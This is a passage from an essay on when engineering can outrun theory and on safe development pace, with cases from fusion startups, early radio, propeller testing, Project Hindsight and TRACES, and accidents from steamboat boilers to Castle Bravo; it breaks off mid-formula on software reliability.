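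But a company can be academic in Heninger's sense and still build before it understands. Kingham called Tokamak Energy's method trial and error, yet two of its founders came from the laboratory that housed the Joint European Torus, and they chose the type of machine with the most research behind it. They also based their case for small reactors on a calculation, which used a fitted formula and an optimistic H factor. Kingham's description fits how the company built its machines better than how it chose what to build.

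Helion looks more like an engineering-first company. Kirtley told Power Magazine that its philosophy is to "build, test, iterate, and repeat as fast as possible." According to Pihl, about a quarter of the staff are scientists, another quarter are engineers, and most of the rest are technicians. Pihl said Helion builds machines before fully understanding them because the eleven equations that govern the plasma are very hard to solve accurately. But the company uses models to plan each machine. Pihl said the models are "very predictive" for small steps, and that the step from Trenta to Polaris was no larger than earlier ones. Polaris has 3,800 diagnostic instruments, and Helion used the machine's deuterium–tritium shots partly to check its physics models.

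Marconi tried hundreds of metal filings with no theory to choose between them. None of these companies works that way, because their machines cost too much, even if a failed shot harms hardly anyone. Yet all of them depend on something they can't fully explain. Laberge said that how fast heat would escape from General Fusion's plasma "cannot be calculated from first principles," and that if it escaped faster than expected, he could make the machine bigger. Commonwealth has far more data than General Fusion, but it too relies on a formula fitted to data, which it uses for confinement time.

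## The conditions under which engineering can outrun theory

The cost of a trial is one of five conditions that seem to decide how far builders can get without an explanation:

- trials are cheap
- results come quickly
- success is easy to measure
- small changes have small effects
- a failed trial does limited harm

Price and speed determine how many designs a builder can try, but a cheap test can still be slow. A forester can plant a new variety of tree for very little money, and then has to wait decades to see how it grows.

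A builder also has to recognize an improvement. Marconi judged most of his changes by range, which was easy to measure. De Forest judged his bulbs by listening through an earpiece, and the bulbs varied a great deal, so he could easily mistake a good bulb for a good design.

If small changes have small effects, a design close to a good one is usually fairly good too, so a builder can improve it step by step. Issues in Science and Technology reports that Frances Arnold changed only one or two amino acids in each enzyme. Most of the altered enzymes failed, but a few still worked well enough to build on.

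Step-by-step improvement becomes much harder when the parts of a device affect one another. Suppose a device has ten parts and each part comes in ten versions. If the best version of each part doesn't depend on the other parts, the builder can test one part at a time and needs at most 100 trials. If it depends on all the other parts, there are ten billion (10<sup>10</sup>) combinations to search.

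The earlier calculation of when theory is worth its price counted only money, so harm has to be counted separately. Giving a patient an untested drug, for example, may cost almost nothing and still be dangerous.

### Scoring radio and fusion

| Condition | Early radio | Audion | Tokamaks | Laser fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap trials | Yes on the bench, no for large stations | Yes | Yes for shots, no for machines | No |
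| Quick results | Yes | Yes | Yes for shots, no for machines | Partly |
| Success easy to measure | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Yes for the yield, no for its causes |
| Small changes, small effects | Mostly | No | Mostly | No |
| Limited harm from failure | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Mostly |

Early radio ranks highest in the table, and its builders also made the most progress by trial and error. Laser fusion ranks lowest, and its designers relied heavily on simulation.

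Several of these scores are open to dispute. Radio's high scores apply mainly to the years before 1900. By 1901 a failed aerial meant a wrecked construction project, and people still argue about whether Marconi heard a signal in Newfoundland. Tuning was an exception to the rule about small changes, since a modest mismatch between two circuits could ruin a transmitter.

The audion scores badly on whether small changes have small effects, because a trace of gas could completely change a tube's behaviour. It would score better if only the grid voltage counted, since Armstrong's curve was smooth. Tokamaks usually respond gradually to their controls, but a plasma can also jump into H-mode or disrupt. Disruptions can damage a tokamak, and debris has damaged the optics at NIF, so neither tokamaks nor laser fusion gets full marks for limited harm, although the damage has mostly been to equipment.

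Laser fusion gets a mixed score for measurement because a builder needs to know whether a trial worked and, if it failed, why. NIF's researchers could measure the fusion yield of every shot, but they needed years of experiments to find out which flaws were reducing it.

The audion also shows that the conditions are not enough by themselves. Its trials were cheap, quick and harmless, but it hardly improved for six years, partly because de Forest's theory led him to adjust the gas in the tube instead of removing it.

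With only four cases and five conditions, the table can't show which conditions matter most. Anyone filling it in also knows how each technology turned out, which may influence the scores.

### Varying one feature at a time

Engineers can sometimes deliberately create good conditions for trial. In 1916 William Durand and Everett Lesley, engineers at Stanford University, began testing aircraft propellers for the American government's aeronautics committee. They tested 125 propellers over ten years under a $4,000 contract (Painter, 2023, *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection*). That is $32 per propeller, not counting anything the university contributed.

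They kept the cost down by using models three feet across in a wind tunnel, which they built from wooden rings and varnished cotton sheeting. Durand, in *Experimental Research on Air Propellers*, explains how it worked. A fan drew air past the model, usually at about 30 or 40 miles an hour, while a motor turned the propeller at different speeds. The propeller's shaft could slide lengthwise, so its pull moved a lever connected to a weighing scale, which gave the thrust. A spring in the drive shaft twisted under the load, and the angle of twist gave the torque, or turning force. An engineer can calculate the propeller's efficiency from these measurements:

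efficiency = (thrust × air speed) / (2π × turns per second × torque)

This is the useful power that the propeller delivers divided by the power that the motor supplies.

Durand and Lesley designed their propellers in families, systematically changing features such as blade twist from one model to the next. The engineer and historian Walter Vincenti called this method parameter variation, and used the propeller tests as a case study in the book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*. He argued that the method is valuable because it gives engineers reliable design data when they have no theory that can supply it.

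Parameter variation differs from Marconi's method, although both rely on trial. Marconi kept whatever made his signals travel farther and went on to the next trial. Durand and Lesley tested models across the whole range of likely designs and recorded how all of them performed, including the poor ones. Designers could then use the results to match a propeller to an engine and airframe they had never seen.

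The method still needs a little theory, because a designer has to get from the model to the full-size propeller. Two propellers of the same shape should perform alike if they have the same value of

air speed / (turns per second × diameter)

A three-foot model in a 40-mile-an-hour wind can therefore stand in for a nine-foot propeller flying at 120 miles an hour and turning at the same rate. The rule doesn't predict how efficient either will be. It is also approximate, so Durand and Lesley checked it by testing five full-size propellers on an aircraft, in *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight*. The propellers' efficiencies in flight were close to those of the models, but they produced somewhat more thrust and absorbed somewhat more power than the models had suggested.

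Theorists later used the same data to look for the mechanism of propeller action. *Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests* compared the speed of the blade tips with the speed of the air behind the propeller. In normal flight, the graph was a straight line whose slope depended mainly on blade width. Austin's measurements at sea had been useful to physicists in the same way. Experiments can also show whether a theory is good enough to design with, as Vincenti (2001) discusses in *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*.

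Parameter variation requires many more tests as the number of features grows. If each feature has three versions, testing every combination takes 243 propellers for five features and 59,049 for ten. Engineers also need a small, cheap model that behaves like the real thing. A three-foot propeller behaves much like a nine-foot one, but engineers can't learn what happens after ignition from a fuel capsule too small to ignite.

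### Why some techniques stop improving

Builders who succeed by trial may still find it hard to make further progress. The economic historian Joel Mokyr calls what people know about why a technique works its epistemic base. In *The Gifts of Athena*, he argues that a technique can work even if this base is very narrow, but that people then struggle to improve it or adapt it to new conditions. He adds that they waste effort on ideas that a better-informed inventor would know to be impossible.

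A good measure of success is one of the conditions that trial and error needs, and in sanitation it came from theory. Before the germ theory, reformers judged water by its look, smell and taste, and they made only limited progress against disease, according to Works in Progress. After scientists identified microbes as the cause, reformers knew what to measure, and engineers began to add chlorine to drinking water.

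Other cases fit less well. Arnold's enzymes improved through ten rounds of changes that no one could explain, and Marconi kept increasing his range for years while he was mistaken about how the waves travelled.

Mokyr's claim is also hard to test, because nobody has an independent way to measure how wide an epistemic base is. If a technique keeps improving, a historian can always conclude that its base was wide enough. Mokyr also counts catalogues and observed regularities as part of the base, so Durand and Lesley widened the base of propeller design without explaining how propellers work. A weaker version of the claim seems right. Progress by trial tends to slow once builders have tried the changes they can think of, and an explanation often suggests new ones.

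### Patents and interacting parts

Fleming and Sorenson (2004), in *Science as a map in technological search*, use American patents to test more systematically when science helps. They treat an invention as a combination of components and argue that science leads inventors more directly to useful combinations, helps them avoid fruitless ones, and encourages them to continue after discouraging results.

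They measured a patent's usefulness by counting how many later patents cited it, and took references to scientific publications as a sign that its inventors had drawn on science. The patent office sorts inventions into thousands of narrow categories, and they treated these as the components of each invention. They then estimated how strongly the components interacted from how inventors had combined them before. Suppose two components have each appeared in 100 patents, one alongside 80 different partners and the other alongside only five. The first is probably easy to use in new combinations, while the second probably works only in particular surroundings.

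Patents that cited science had the greatest advantage when their components interacted strongly, as the example of the ten parts would suggest. An inventor can improve independent parts one at a time, but when parts interact there are far too many combinations to try, so it helps more to know which ones are promising.

The result has some weaknesses. Citations measure a patent's influence, which is not quite the same as its usefulness, and inventors who cite science may also have more money or better laboratories. But the data include many patents that hardly anyone cited, so the result isn't based only on famous successes.

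### Hindsight and TRACES

In the 1960s two American government agencies sponsored studies of how much new technology owed to science, and the studies reached opposite conclusions. Investigators for the Defense Department compared 20 weapons and other military systems with their predecessors and traced the improvements to "events," each consisting of a new idea and the work that tested it. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project Hindsight* (1969) describes 710 such events and classifies 91 percent as research in technology rather than science.

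Much of the useful recent science came after the technology. The investigators called it a "mop-up" effort, done when engineers were already using a technology with some success but didn't know in detail why it worked. Noisy torpedo propellers, for example, led scientists to study cavitation, the formation of bubbles in fast-moving water, and engineers used the results to design quieter propellers.

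The advances in a system also tended to reinforce one another. Sherwin and Isenson's *Project Hindsight*, a summary published in *Science*, attributes the improvements largely to the combined effect of many innovations, only 10 percent of which existed when engineers designed the earlier systems.

The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research, commissioned a study in response. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) covers five innovations: magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation, a way of trapping molecules in a frozen gas to study them. It traces some of the research back to the 1850s. About 70 percent of the events it identifies were "nonmission" research, done without a practical use in mind. This research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation.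 The history of ferrites, which early computers used for memory, began with work on crystal chemistry in 1895, more than half a century before their first commercial use in computers.

In TRACES, about 70 percent of the nonmission research was complete 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38 percent of the research aimed at a particular use. Hindsight covered only about 20 years, so its investigators would have missed most work this early.

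But the shorter period can't explain the whole disagreement. Of every 100 events in TRACES, about 70 were nonmission research, and a 20-year limit would keep about 21 of those. Even if it kept all 30 other events, nonmission research would make up 21 of the remaining 51, or about 41 percent. Hindsight classed only about 9 percent of its events as science of any kind.

The choice of cases probably explains some of the remaining gap. Hindsight studied new versions of existing kinds of weapon, such as the second Minuteman missile, whose designers could start from something that worked. TRACES covered innovations that were new when they appeared, and followed them only up to that point. The two studies also classified events differently, so the first demonstration of a new concept could count as technology in Hindsight and as nonmission research in TRACES. Each sponsor also had an interest in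 the answer, since the Defense Department wanted weapons for its money and the National Science Foundation wanted to justify basic research.

Counting events also hides how much each one mattered. The transistor changed almost every later weapon, but it could carry no more weight in the count than a minor improvement to a fuse. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering acknowledges that basic research was comparatively valuable where it contributed and had been of "immense value" over 50 years or more. If the investigators had counted every use of Newton's laws or Maxwell's equations, the total would have far exceeded the number of recent events.

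The two studies therefore conflict less than they first appear to. Over ten or twenty years, engineers can improve a technology mainly by solving the problems they run into, but they often rely on science from decades earlier. For example, a history of radio that starts in 1894 consists mostly of Marconi's trials, but those trials relied on the theory Maxwell developed in the 1860s.

In at least three of the projects Hindsight studied, including the Lance missile, development began after assurances that the necessary knowledge was already available. Those assurances were wrong because the designers had extrapolated too optimistically from their experience. For Lance, about 41 percent of the traced events came after development had started.

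### The missing failures

Survivorship bias seriously weakens much of the evidence for tinkering. People remember the tinkerers who succeeded and forget most of those who failed, so a history of successes can make trial and error look much more effective than it is.

Suppose 1,000 inventors work by trial and error and 5 percent succeed, while 100 work from a good theory and 30 percent succeed. Trial and error then produces 50 successes and theory produces 30. A historian who studies only the successes will find that more than 60 percent came from trial and error, even though inventors with a theory were six times as likely to succeed.

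Project Hindsight's investigators studied only successful systems and had no control group, partly because failure is hard to define. The Navaho missile, for example, never entered service, but engineers used a great deal of its technology elsewhere.

The problem also affects popular arguments for tinkering. *In defense of science* (Gad-el-Hak, 2017) describes the view of the writer Matt Ridley and the biochemist Terence Kealey that practical tinkering drives technology and science mostly follows. Ridley points out that at least 23 people had invented some version of the light bulb before Edison, and argues from this that such inventions are more or less inevitable. But the example also shows how many earlier attempts one famous success can obscure, and the 23 don't include anyone who tried and failed to produce light.

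Defenders of science can make the same mistake. Gad-el-Hak lists penicillin, the laser and other benefits of basic research, but admits that such research doesn't often lead to a product. Histories of radio naturally give more space to Maxwell than to physicists whose theories led nowhere.

A single clear example is enough to show that engineering can outrun theory, so survivorship bias doesn't affect that claim. But it does mean that a list of examples can't be used to estimate how often trial succeeds. It also weakens the case for the five conditions, which are drawn mostly from technologies that eventually worked. A proper test would need to include projects that met all five conditions and still failed, and few people keep records of those. De Forest's flame detector is a rare exception, and we know about it mainly because he later became famous for the audion.

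The evidence about interacting parts is the least affected, because the patent study included inventions that hardly anyone found useful. The evidence for the other conditions comes more from case histories.

Failures missing from the historical record matter least when trials are cheap and harmless, because a tinkerer with a poor chance of success loses only some time and money. But if a failed trial could kill people, a builder needs to know how often such trials fail, and can't learn that from a history that records only successes.

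## Accidents when designs went beyond what was understood

People keep better records of trials that killed someone than of trials that came to nothing. Those records suggest four ways in which a gap in knowledge leads to harm. Builders may neglect an effect that was too small to matter in earlier designs. They may gradually use up the margin that protected them from what they didn't know. The harm may appear years later, after many more people have taken the same risk. Or the people in charge may ignore a correct theory that someone already has. More science would have prevented some of these accidents but not others, and several had more than one cause.

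### Steam boilers

James Watt's engines used steam at little more than atmospheric pressure. From about 1800 engineers built high-pressure engines, which were smaller and lighter for the same power and so suited American riverboats. But water under pressure stays liquid well above its normal boiling point, and if a boiler splits, some of it turns to steam at once and expands more than a thousandfold.

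For a cylindrical boiler, the stress that pulls the plates apart is

stress = pressure × radius / thickness

In a boiler one metre across, with plates 6 millimetres thick and steam at 0.7 newtons per square millimetre (about seven times atmospheric pressure), the stress in the plates is 0.7 × 500 / 6, or about 58 newtons per square millimetre. If the riveted seams fail at 150, the boiler is 2.6 times as strong as it needs to be. Rust that eats away half the thickness reduces this to 1.3. If the water then runs low and the fire heats the bare iron until it loses a third of its strength, the boiler bursts. The crew can't see most of this happening, so a boat can run for years with little margin left.

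Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies software safety, compares the two technologies in an essay reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). She argues that engineers quickly learned how steam behaves in an engine's cylinder but understood much less about corrosion and the causes of boiler explosions. Between 1816 and 1848, 233 explosions on American steamboats killed 2,562 people, according to the lecture slides *Topics in Software Safety*.

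In 1824 members of Congress discussed banning high-pressure engines from steamboats. They had almost no information about boilers, and the proposal died, as Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* recounts. Philadelphia mechanics and inventors founded the Franklin Institute the same year, and it later spent six years investigating explosions. This was the first technical investigation the federal government helped pay for, according to *Exploding Steamboats, Senate Debates, and Technical Reports*. The Institute's researchers corrected popular myths about boilers, wrote guidelines for building them and urged Congress to regulate.

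Inspectors needed the research to know what to look for, but stopping owners from running worn boilers too hard also took enforceable limits. In 1838 Congress passed a law that required inspections but set no clear standards for them, and boilers continued to burst. A stricter law in 1852 limited pressures and required tests and licensed engineers. In Britain the engineer William Fairbairn investigated many explosions and blamed bad construction or careless management. According to Electric Scotland, people with little scientific training often made the engines for the northern mills.

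### Bridges

In 1977 the British engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker published a study of 143 structural accidents. They found that major collapses followed when a weakness emerged in a well-established type of bridge, according to Brady's *The 30 year failure cycle*. Sibly's thesis, quoted in American Scientist, was mainly about failures due to "the extrapolation of existing design or construction procedures." Designers are cautious with a new type of bridge. As it succeeds, they make it longer and more slender and reduce its safety margin, until an effect they had safely ignored becomes the most important one. Radio engineers made a similar mistake when they applied the Austin–Cohen formula to short waves, though theirs didn't put anyone in physical danger.

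Buckling is a good example. A long strut can bow sideways and fold under a load well below the one that would crush the metal. For struts of the same cross-section, the buckling load is proportional to 1/length², so doubling the length cuts it to a quarter. A designer can ignore buckling in a short, thick strut, but not in a long, thin one. The engineers of the Quebec Bridge lengthened its main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet without properly recalculating its weight. In August 1907, during construction, struts in the lower part of the bridge buckled, and 75 workers died.

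The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State allowed for a steady wind pushing against the side, but not for the way wind can set a deck in motion. They made the deck only 8 feet deep over a span of 2,800 feet, which made it far more flexible than most earlier decks. In November 1940, in a wind of about 40 miles an hour, the deck began to twist. The twisting changed the flow of air around the deck, and the air then twisted it further until it broke up.

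London's Millennium Bridge, which opened in 2000, had a similar fault but did not collapse. Its designers had assumed that pedestrians push only downward, according to AISC (2006). People also push slightly sideways as they walk. When the bridge began to sway, they adjusted their steps to match, which made the swaying worse. Engineers had to close the bridge and fit dampers.

Sibly and Walker based their theory on five major collapses, in 1847, 1879, 1907, 1940 and 1970, which are 28 to 33 years apart. This regularity is probably less important than it looks. After a bridge in Minneapolis fell in 2007, the engineer Henry Petroski told Discover that the next collapse had been due around 2000 but that 2007 might still be in the range, and a prediction that loose is hard to refute. The explanation of why bridges fail is more convincing than the timetable, although a study of collapses can't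 show how many designers extended a proven type of bridge without a collapse.

More calculation would not necessarily have saved these bridges. Petroski (1995), in *Case Histories and the Study of Structural Failures*, points out that engineers' methods of analysis improved steadily between the 1840s and the 1930s, a period that included some of the worst failures. Scheer (2010), in *Failed Bridges*, found hardly any failures that "more detailed calculation" could have prevented. Engineers had either left what would cause the failure out of their calculations or been rash.

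A neglected effect calls for a different kind of research, into what the calculation leaves out, and that research has to come in time to prevent an accident. A professor at the University of Washington was already testing a model of the Tacoma bridge when the real one fell. The designers could also have learned about the danger from history, since wind had wrecked several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century.

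### X-rays

Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in November 1895, and within months doctors and inventors in many countries were using them. To check how well a tube was working, operators often held a bare hand in front of it and looked at the bones on a glowing screen. The test was cheap, quick and easy to read, so it suited trial and error. But radiation burns took days or weeks to appear, and cancers took years. Many operators lost fingers or hands. Clarence Dally, who worked on X-rays for Thomas Edison, lost both arms and died of cancer in 1904, and Edison gave up the research.

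The delay hides the harm while the number of people at risk keeps growing. Suppose the number of operators doubles every year and an injury takes eight years to appear. By the time the first 100 operators fall ill, 25,600 people are working in the same way.

In 1896 the American engineer Elihu Thomson deliberately exposed one finger to an X-ray tube, watched it swell and blister over the following weeks, and warned others. Such a test could show that X-rays caused burns, but not that they caused cancer. Biologists would not understand how radiation damages cells for decades, so science could have prevented the cancers only if it had been far ahead of the technology. Operators could still have kept their hands out of the beam as a precaution, and Thomson's warning gave them good reason to.

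### The Atlantic cable of 1858

The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic is the usual example of a practical man who ignored a correct theory. An insulated wire under water stores charge, much as a Leyden jar does, with the copper on one side of the insulation and the sea on the other. Each pulse has to charge the wire as it travels, so it arrives late and smeared out. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, showed that this delay depends on the wire's total resistance multiplied by its total capacitance. Both are proportional to length, so

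delay ∝ length²

The Atlantic cable would be nearly 2,000 miles long, more than six times as long as any before it. A cable six times as long would delay signals 36 times as much, unless the company used a thicker wire and more insulation.

Wildman Whitehouse, a surgeon who had taken up electrical experiments, rejected this "law of squares" as "a fiction of the schools." He had measured a delay of 0.08 seconds through 83 miles of wire and 0.79 seconds through 498 miles. Thomson's law seemed to predict 2.9 seconds for the longer wire. Thomson answered that the results didn't contradict his theory, because the batteries and receivers had affected them. The company made Whitehouse its electrician, and Thomson joined the board.

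The company's directors couldn't easily have told who was right. Hunt (2020), in *Wildman Whitehouse, William Thomson, and the First Atlantic Cable*, shows that Thomson had made a serious mistake of his own. He had blamed a Black Sea cable's slowness on this delay, and later conceded that its instruments were at fault. Michael Faraday, the most respected electrical scientist in Britain, wrongly said in public that a thicker wire would be slower.

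The company was also in a hurry. Its American founder, Cyrus Field, had promised investors a working cable within about ten months. When Whitehouse asked for three months to test samples, Field replied, by Whitehouse's account, "Pooh, nonsense." The company chose a core with 107 pounds of copper per nautical mile, although its chief engineer later said he had wanted 392. Thomson then discovered that copper from one supplier conducted almost twice as well as copper from another, but the manufacturers had already nearly finished 2,500 miles of cable.

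Ships finished laying the cable on August 5, 1858. Thomson had designed a receiver that used a beam of light and a tiny mirror to detect very weak currents. Whitehouse preferred to send strong currents from induction coils five feet long. Linda Hall Library's *E. O. Wildman Whitehouse* puts the coils' output at perhaps 2,000 volts. Whitehouse's own receivers barely worked, and the operators in Ireland soon switched to Thomson's. By early September the cable had effectively stopped working.

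An official inquiry in 1861 blamed the high voltage. Thomson, quoted in *Engineering Wonders of the World*, was certain that twenty ordinary battery cells and his receiver would have kept the cable working. Twenty such cells give about 22 volts, roughly a ninetieth of the coils' voltage. But no one could test Thomson's claim, and he had a stake in the rival instrument, his own receiver.

Hunt spreads the blame more widely. Hot sun had softened the insulation in 1857, letting the copper drift off centre until its covering was thin in places. The cable then spent the winter in open sheds. Whitehouse used his coils steadily in Ireland for only a few days, though the operators in Newfoundland used theirs for longer. High voltage most likely worsened existing faults.

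A fault also gives an operator a reason to raise the voltage. If the insulation fails ten miles from Ireland and the leak has the same resistance as ten miles of cable, only 1/200 of the current sent from Ireland reaches Newfoundland. The operator can make up for the loss with a higher voltage, but this burns the leak wider.

The theory the company needed already existed, but the company did not have time to settle the dispute with a fair test before it ordered the cable.

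### Castle Bravo

On March 1, 1954, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The test, called Castle Bravo, released 15 megatons, the energy of 15 million tons of TNT. The scientists had expected 6 to 7 megatons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*.

The first American hydrogen device, in 1952, used liquid deuterium, which needs bulky refrigeration. The Bravo bomb used a new fuel, lithium deuteride, which is a solid compound of lithium and deuterium. When a fission bomb sets off this fuel, neutrons strike the lithium and produce tritium, which fuses with the deuterium and releases more fast neutrons.

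Lithium has two natural forms. Lithium-6 produces tritium even with slow neutrons, while lithium-7 needs fast ones. Atomic Archive's *"Bravo" Both Triumphs and Fails* says that 40 percent of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-6. The usual explanation is that the designers treated the other 60 percent as inert, but it burned too. The arithmetic seems to support this, since counting all the lithium as active instead of 40 percent gives 2.5 times as much, and the actual yield of 15 megatons was 2.5 times the expected 6. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* likewise says that the scientists had not realized how much the fuel would contribute.

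Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call the lithium-7 explanation false. Both work at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and they agree that its scientists knew little about lithium-7 before the test. Physicists express how likely a reaction is as a cross section, the nucleus's effective size as a target, measured in barns. In March 1954 a Los Alamos physicist published an estimate of 0.05 barns for one of the ways lithium-7 produces tritium. By July the laboratory's estimate for the whole process was 0.325 barns, close to the modern value of 0.302.

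But when Los Alamos scientists recalculated Bravo with modern computer codes, the lithium-7 reactions did not add much to the yield. A Livermore physicist got similar results with that laboratory's codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect other faults in the original calculation, perhaps in its equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure, and say the real cause may never be fully understood. Their paper gives no yields from the new calculations, so outsiders can't check them. Even so, agreement between two laboratories is better evidence than an explanation based on a plausible ratio.

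Bravo's designers therefore probably neglected or badly modelled some effect, but nobody knows which one. If Bates and Chadwick are right, measuring lithium-7 better before the test would not have prevented the accident, and might even have made the designers more confident in a prediction that was still wrong by a factor of more than two.

The explosion lifted huge amounts of pulverized coral, mixed with radioactive debris, into the air. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and reached nearby islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. White ash fell on Rongelap, an atoll about 100 miles to the east, and the Americans took two days to evacuate the people there. One of the fishing boat's 23 crew members died that September. Many of Rongelap's children developed thyroid tumours years later.

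Atomic Archive blames poor weather as well as the unexpectedly high yield. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of the yield, so a bomb 2.5 times as powerful as expected extends that distance by only 36 percent. Fallout is roughly proportional to yield, and the wind determines where it lands. A 6-megaton bomb of the same design in the same wind would have produced about 40 percent as much fallout, so some of these people would probably have been in danger even if the predicted yield had been right.

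A larger safety margin would have protected people better than a somewhat more accurate calculation. The designers were using a new fuel at a scale where they had very little experience, and their other predictions were also poor. Sonicbomb, an enthusiast's site, reports that two devices in the 1954 series yielded more than twice the predicted amount, while another yielded far less than expected. With errors that large, the planners should have cleared an area suited to a much bigger explosion and waited for a safer wind. The public outcry after Bravo contributed to the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

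### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942, twelve years before Bravo, some of the same scientists faced a danger that they could not study by trial and error. At a meeting in Berkeley on the design of an atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the explosion might heat the air enough to make its nitrogen fuse. If each fusion heated the surrounding air enough to cause more, the reaction would spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer took a train to discuss the problem with Arthur Compton, who led the project's work in Chicago. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Compton's later verdict that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take the chance.

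Hans Bethe worked through the problem and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely," as he recalled in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Teller and two colleagues wrote up a fuller argument in 1946, which Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they can form magnesium and helium and release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). As in Lawson's later calculation for fusion reactors, the fire can spread only if this gain exceeds the energy that the hot air loses as X-rays, so the physicists calculated

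safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy gain

and checked whether it stayed above 1 at every temperature.

They did not know how readily nitrogen fuses, so they exaggerated the danger. In one version of the calculation, they assumed that any two nuclei that met would fuse, although electrical repulsion keeps most of them apart. They also assumed that every fusion released the full 17.7 MeV. Even then, the energy lost always exceeded the energy released by fusion. The safety factor fell to about 1.6 at its lowest, just above a temperature of 10 MeV, or 116 billion degrees. A real bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees.

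This calculation did not have to be as accurate as the one for Bravo, whose designers had to predict the yield. Teller and his colleagues needed only to show that one quantity was larger than another, and they could be wrong about the details as long as every error made the danger look worse than it was.

But the calculation was still incomplete at the time of the trial. Oppenheimer and Compton had concluded in 1942 that they needed further experiments to be sure, yet when the first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945, no one had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Physicists at Oak Ridge in Tennessee did so only in the 1950s, with an accelerator built for the purpose, and found that fusion was less likely than Teller's group had assumed. Their experiment safely tested the one uncertain step, and ideally it would have come before the bomb.

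The physicists could also be wrong about fusion. Bethe recalled that in 1942 they thought an atomic bomb might easily ignite liquid deuterium, and later found it very difficult. That mistake was on the safe side, but Bravo's designers later underestimated its yield by a factor of more than two, a larger error than the lowest safety factor of 1.6 would have covered. The bomb's small size was better protection. To heat a large enough ball of air to 10 MeV, a bomb would have had to completely fission more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium, and the one tested in 1945 fissioned about a kilogram.

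## What limits the safe speed of development

Builders can rarely rule out a danger by calculation, the way Teller's group ruled out that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. They usually understand only part of a device and have to decide how fast to develop it while the rest is unexplained.

Wilbur and Orville Wright had this problem with aircraft. Otto Lilienthal, an experienced German glider pilot, lost control of a glider in 1896, fell and broke his neck. No theory could tell the Wrights how to design an aircraft that a pilot could control, and they found the published data on wings unreliable. So they spent years on control before they added an engine. They tested small wings in a wind tunnel and flew gliders on ropes like kites. When they flew aboard the gliders, they stayed low over the soft sand at Kitty Hawk. They learned most of what they needed from trials that were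 unlikely to kill them. They still couldn't make flying safe. In 1908 Orville crashed during a demonstration for the US Army, and his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge, died.

### Setting the pace

Builders in this position can control the size of each step, the safety margin in the design, what they measure during a test, how they contain a failure, and how long they wait for delayed harm to appear.

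How far designers can safely scale up in one step depends on their margin and on what they measure after each step. Suppose they keep the known loads on a structure at half its strength, leaving half as margin, but have neglected an effect that takes up 1 percent of the strength at the present size and grows with the cube of the size. The effect takes up 8 percent at double the size and 64 percent at four times the size, which is more than the margin. If the designers double the size, notice the 8 percent and find its cause, they can stop in time. The structure fails if they go straight to four times the size, or if they double it twice without measuring.

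Containment limits the damage when the other precautions fail. Inspectors test a steam boiler by filling it with cold water at more than its working pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a boiler that fails this test splits without exploding. Distance can also limit the damage, though the exclusion zone around the Castle Bravo nuclear test was too small for the bomb's actual yield.

Waiting often takes the most time. The time needed to reach a given size is roughly

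total time = number of steps × (time to test + time to wait)

A builder who wants to make something a hundred times larger needs seven steps if each one doubles the size, and two if each one multiplies it by ten. If each test takes a month and any harm appears within another month, the seven cautious steps take 14 months and the two bold ones take four. If the harm takes eight years to appear, the cautious steps take almost 57 years and the bold ones about 16, and few people would wait that long. Knowing how the harm arises can help a great deal, because it may point to an early sign of damage that builders can measure instead of waiting for the disease or the collapse.

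### What a clean record proves

People often defend a fast pace by pointing to a record without accidents. How much such a record proves depends on the number of trials. If a device fails in a fraction *p* of trials, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that still fits a clean record reasonably well, statisticians usually set this chance to 5 percent:

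(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 100 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a builder needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the builder needs about 47,000 in all.

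The American space shuttle flew 24 times before the *Challenger* broke up in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Some NASA managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, but 24 successful flights could show only that the chance was below about 1 in 8. *Challenger* also took off in colder weather than any earlier shuttle, and the cold stiffened the rubber seals that failed. The earlier flights were therefore weak evidence that even the next one would be safe.

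Delayed harm further reduces the number of trials that count as evidence of safety. If the number of trials doubles every year and harm takes eight years to appear, as in the X-ray example, only about 117 of the first 30,000 trials are old enough to have shown harm, so the failure rate could be as high as 1 in 39.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined how much testing can prove about computers that control aircraft and other dangerous machines. Suppose an engineer starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and sees it run for a time *t*₀ without failing. They calculate that

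chance of running for a further time *t* = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

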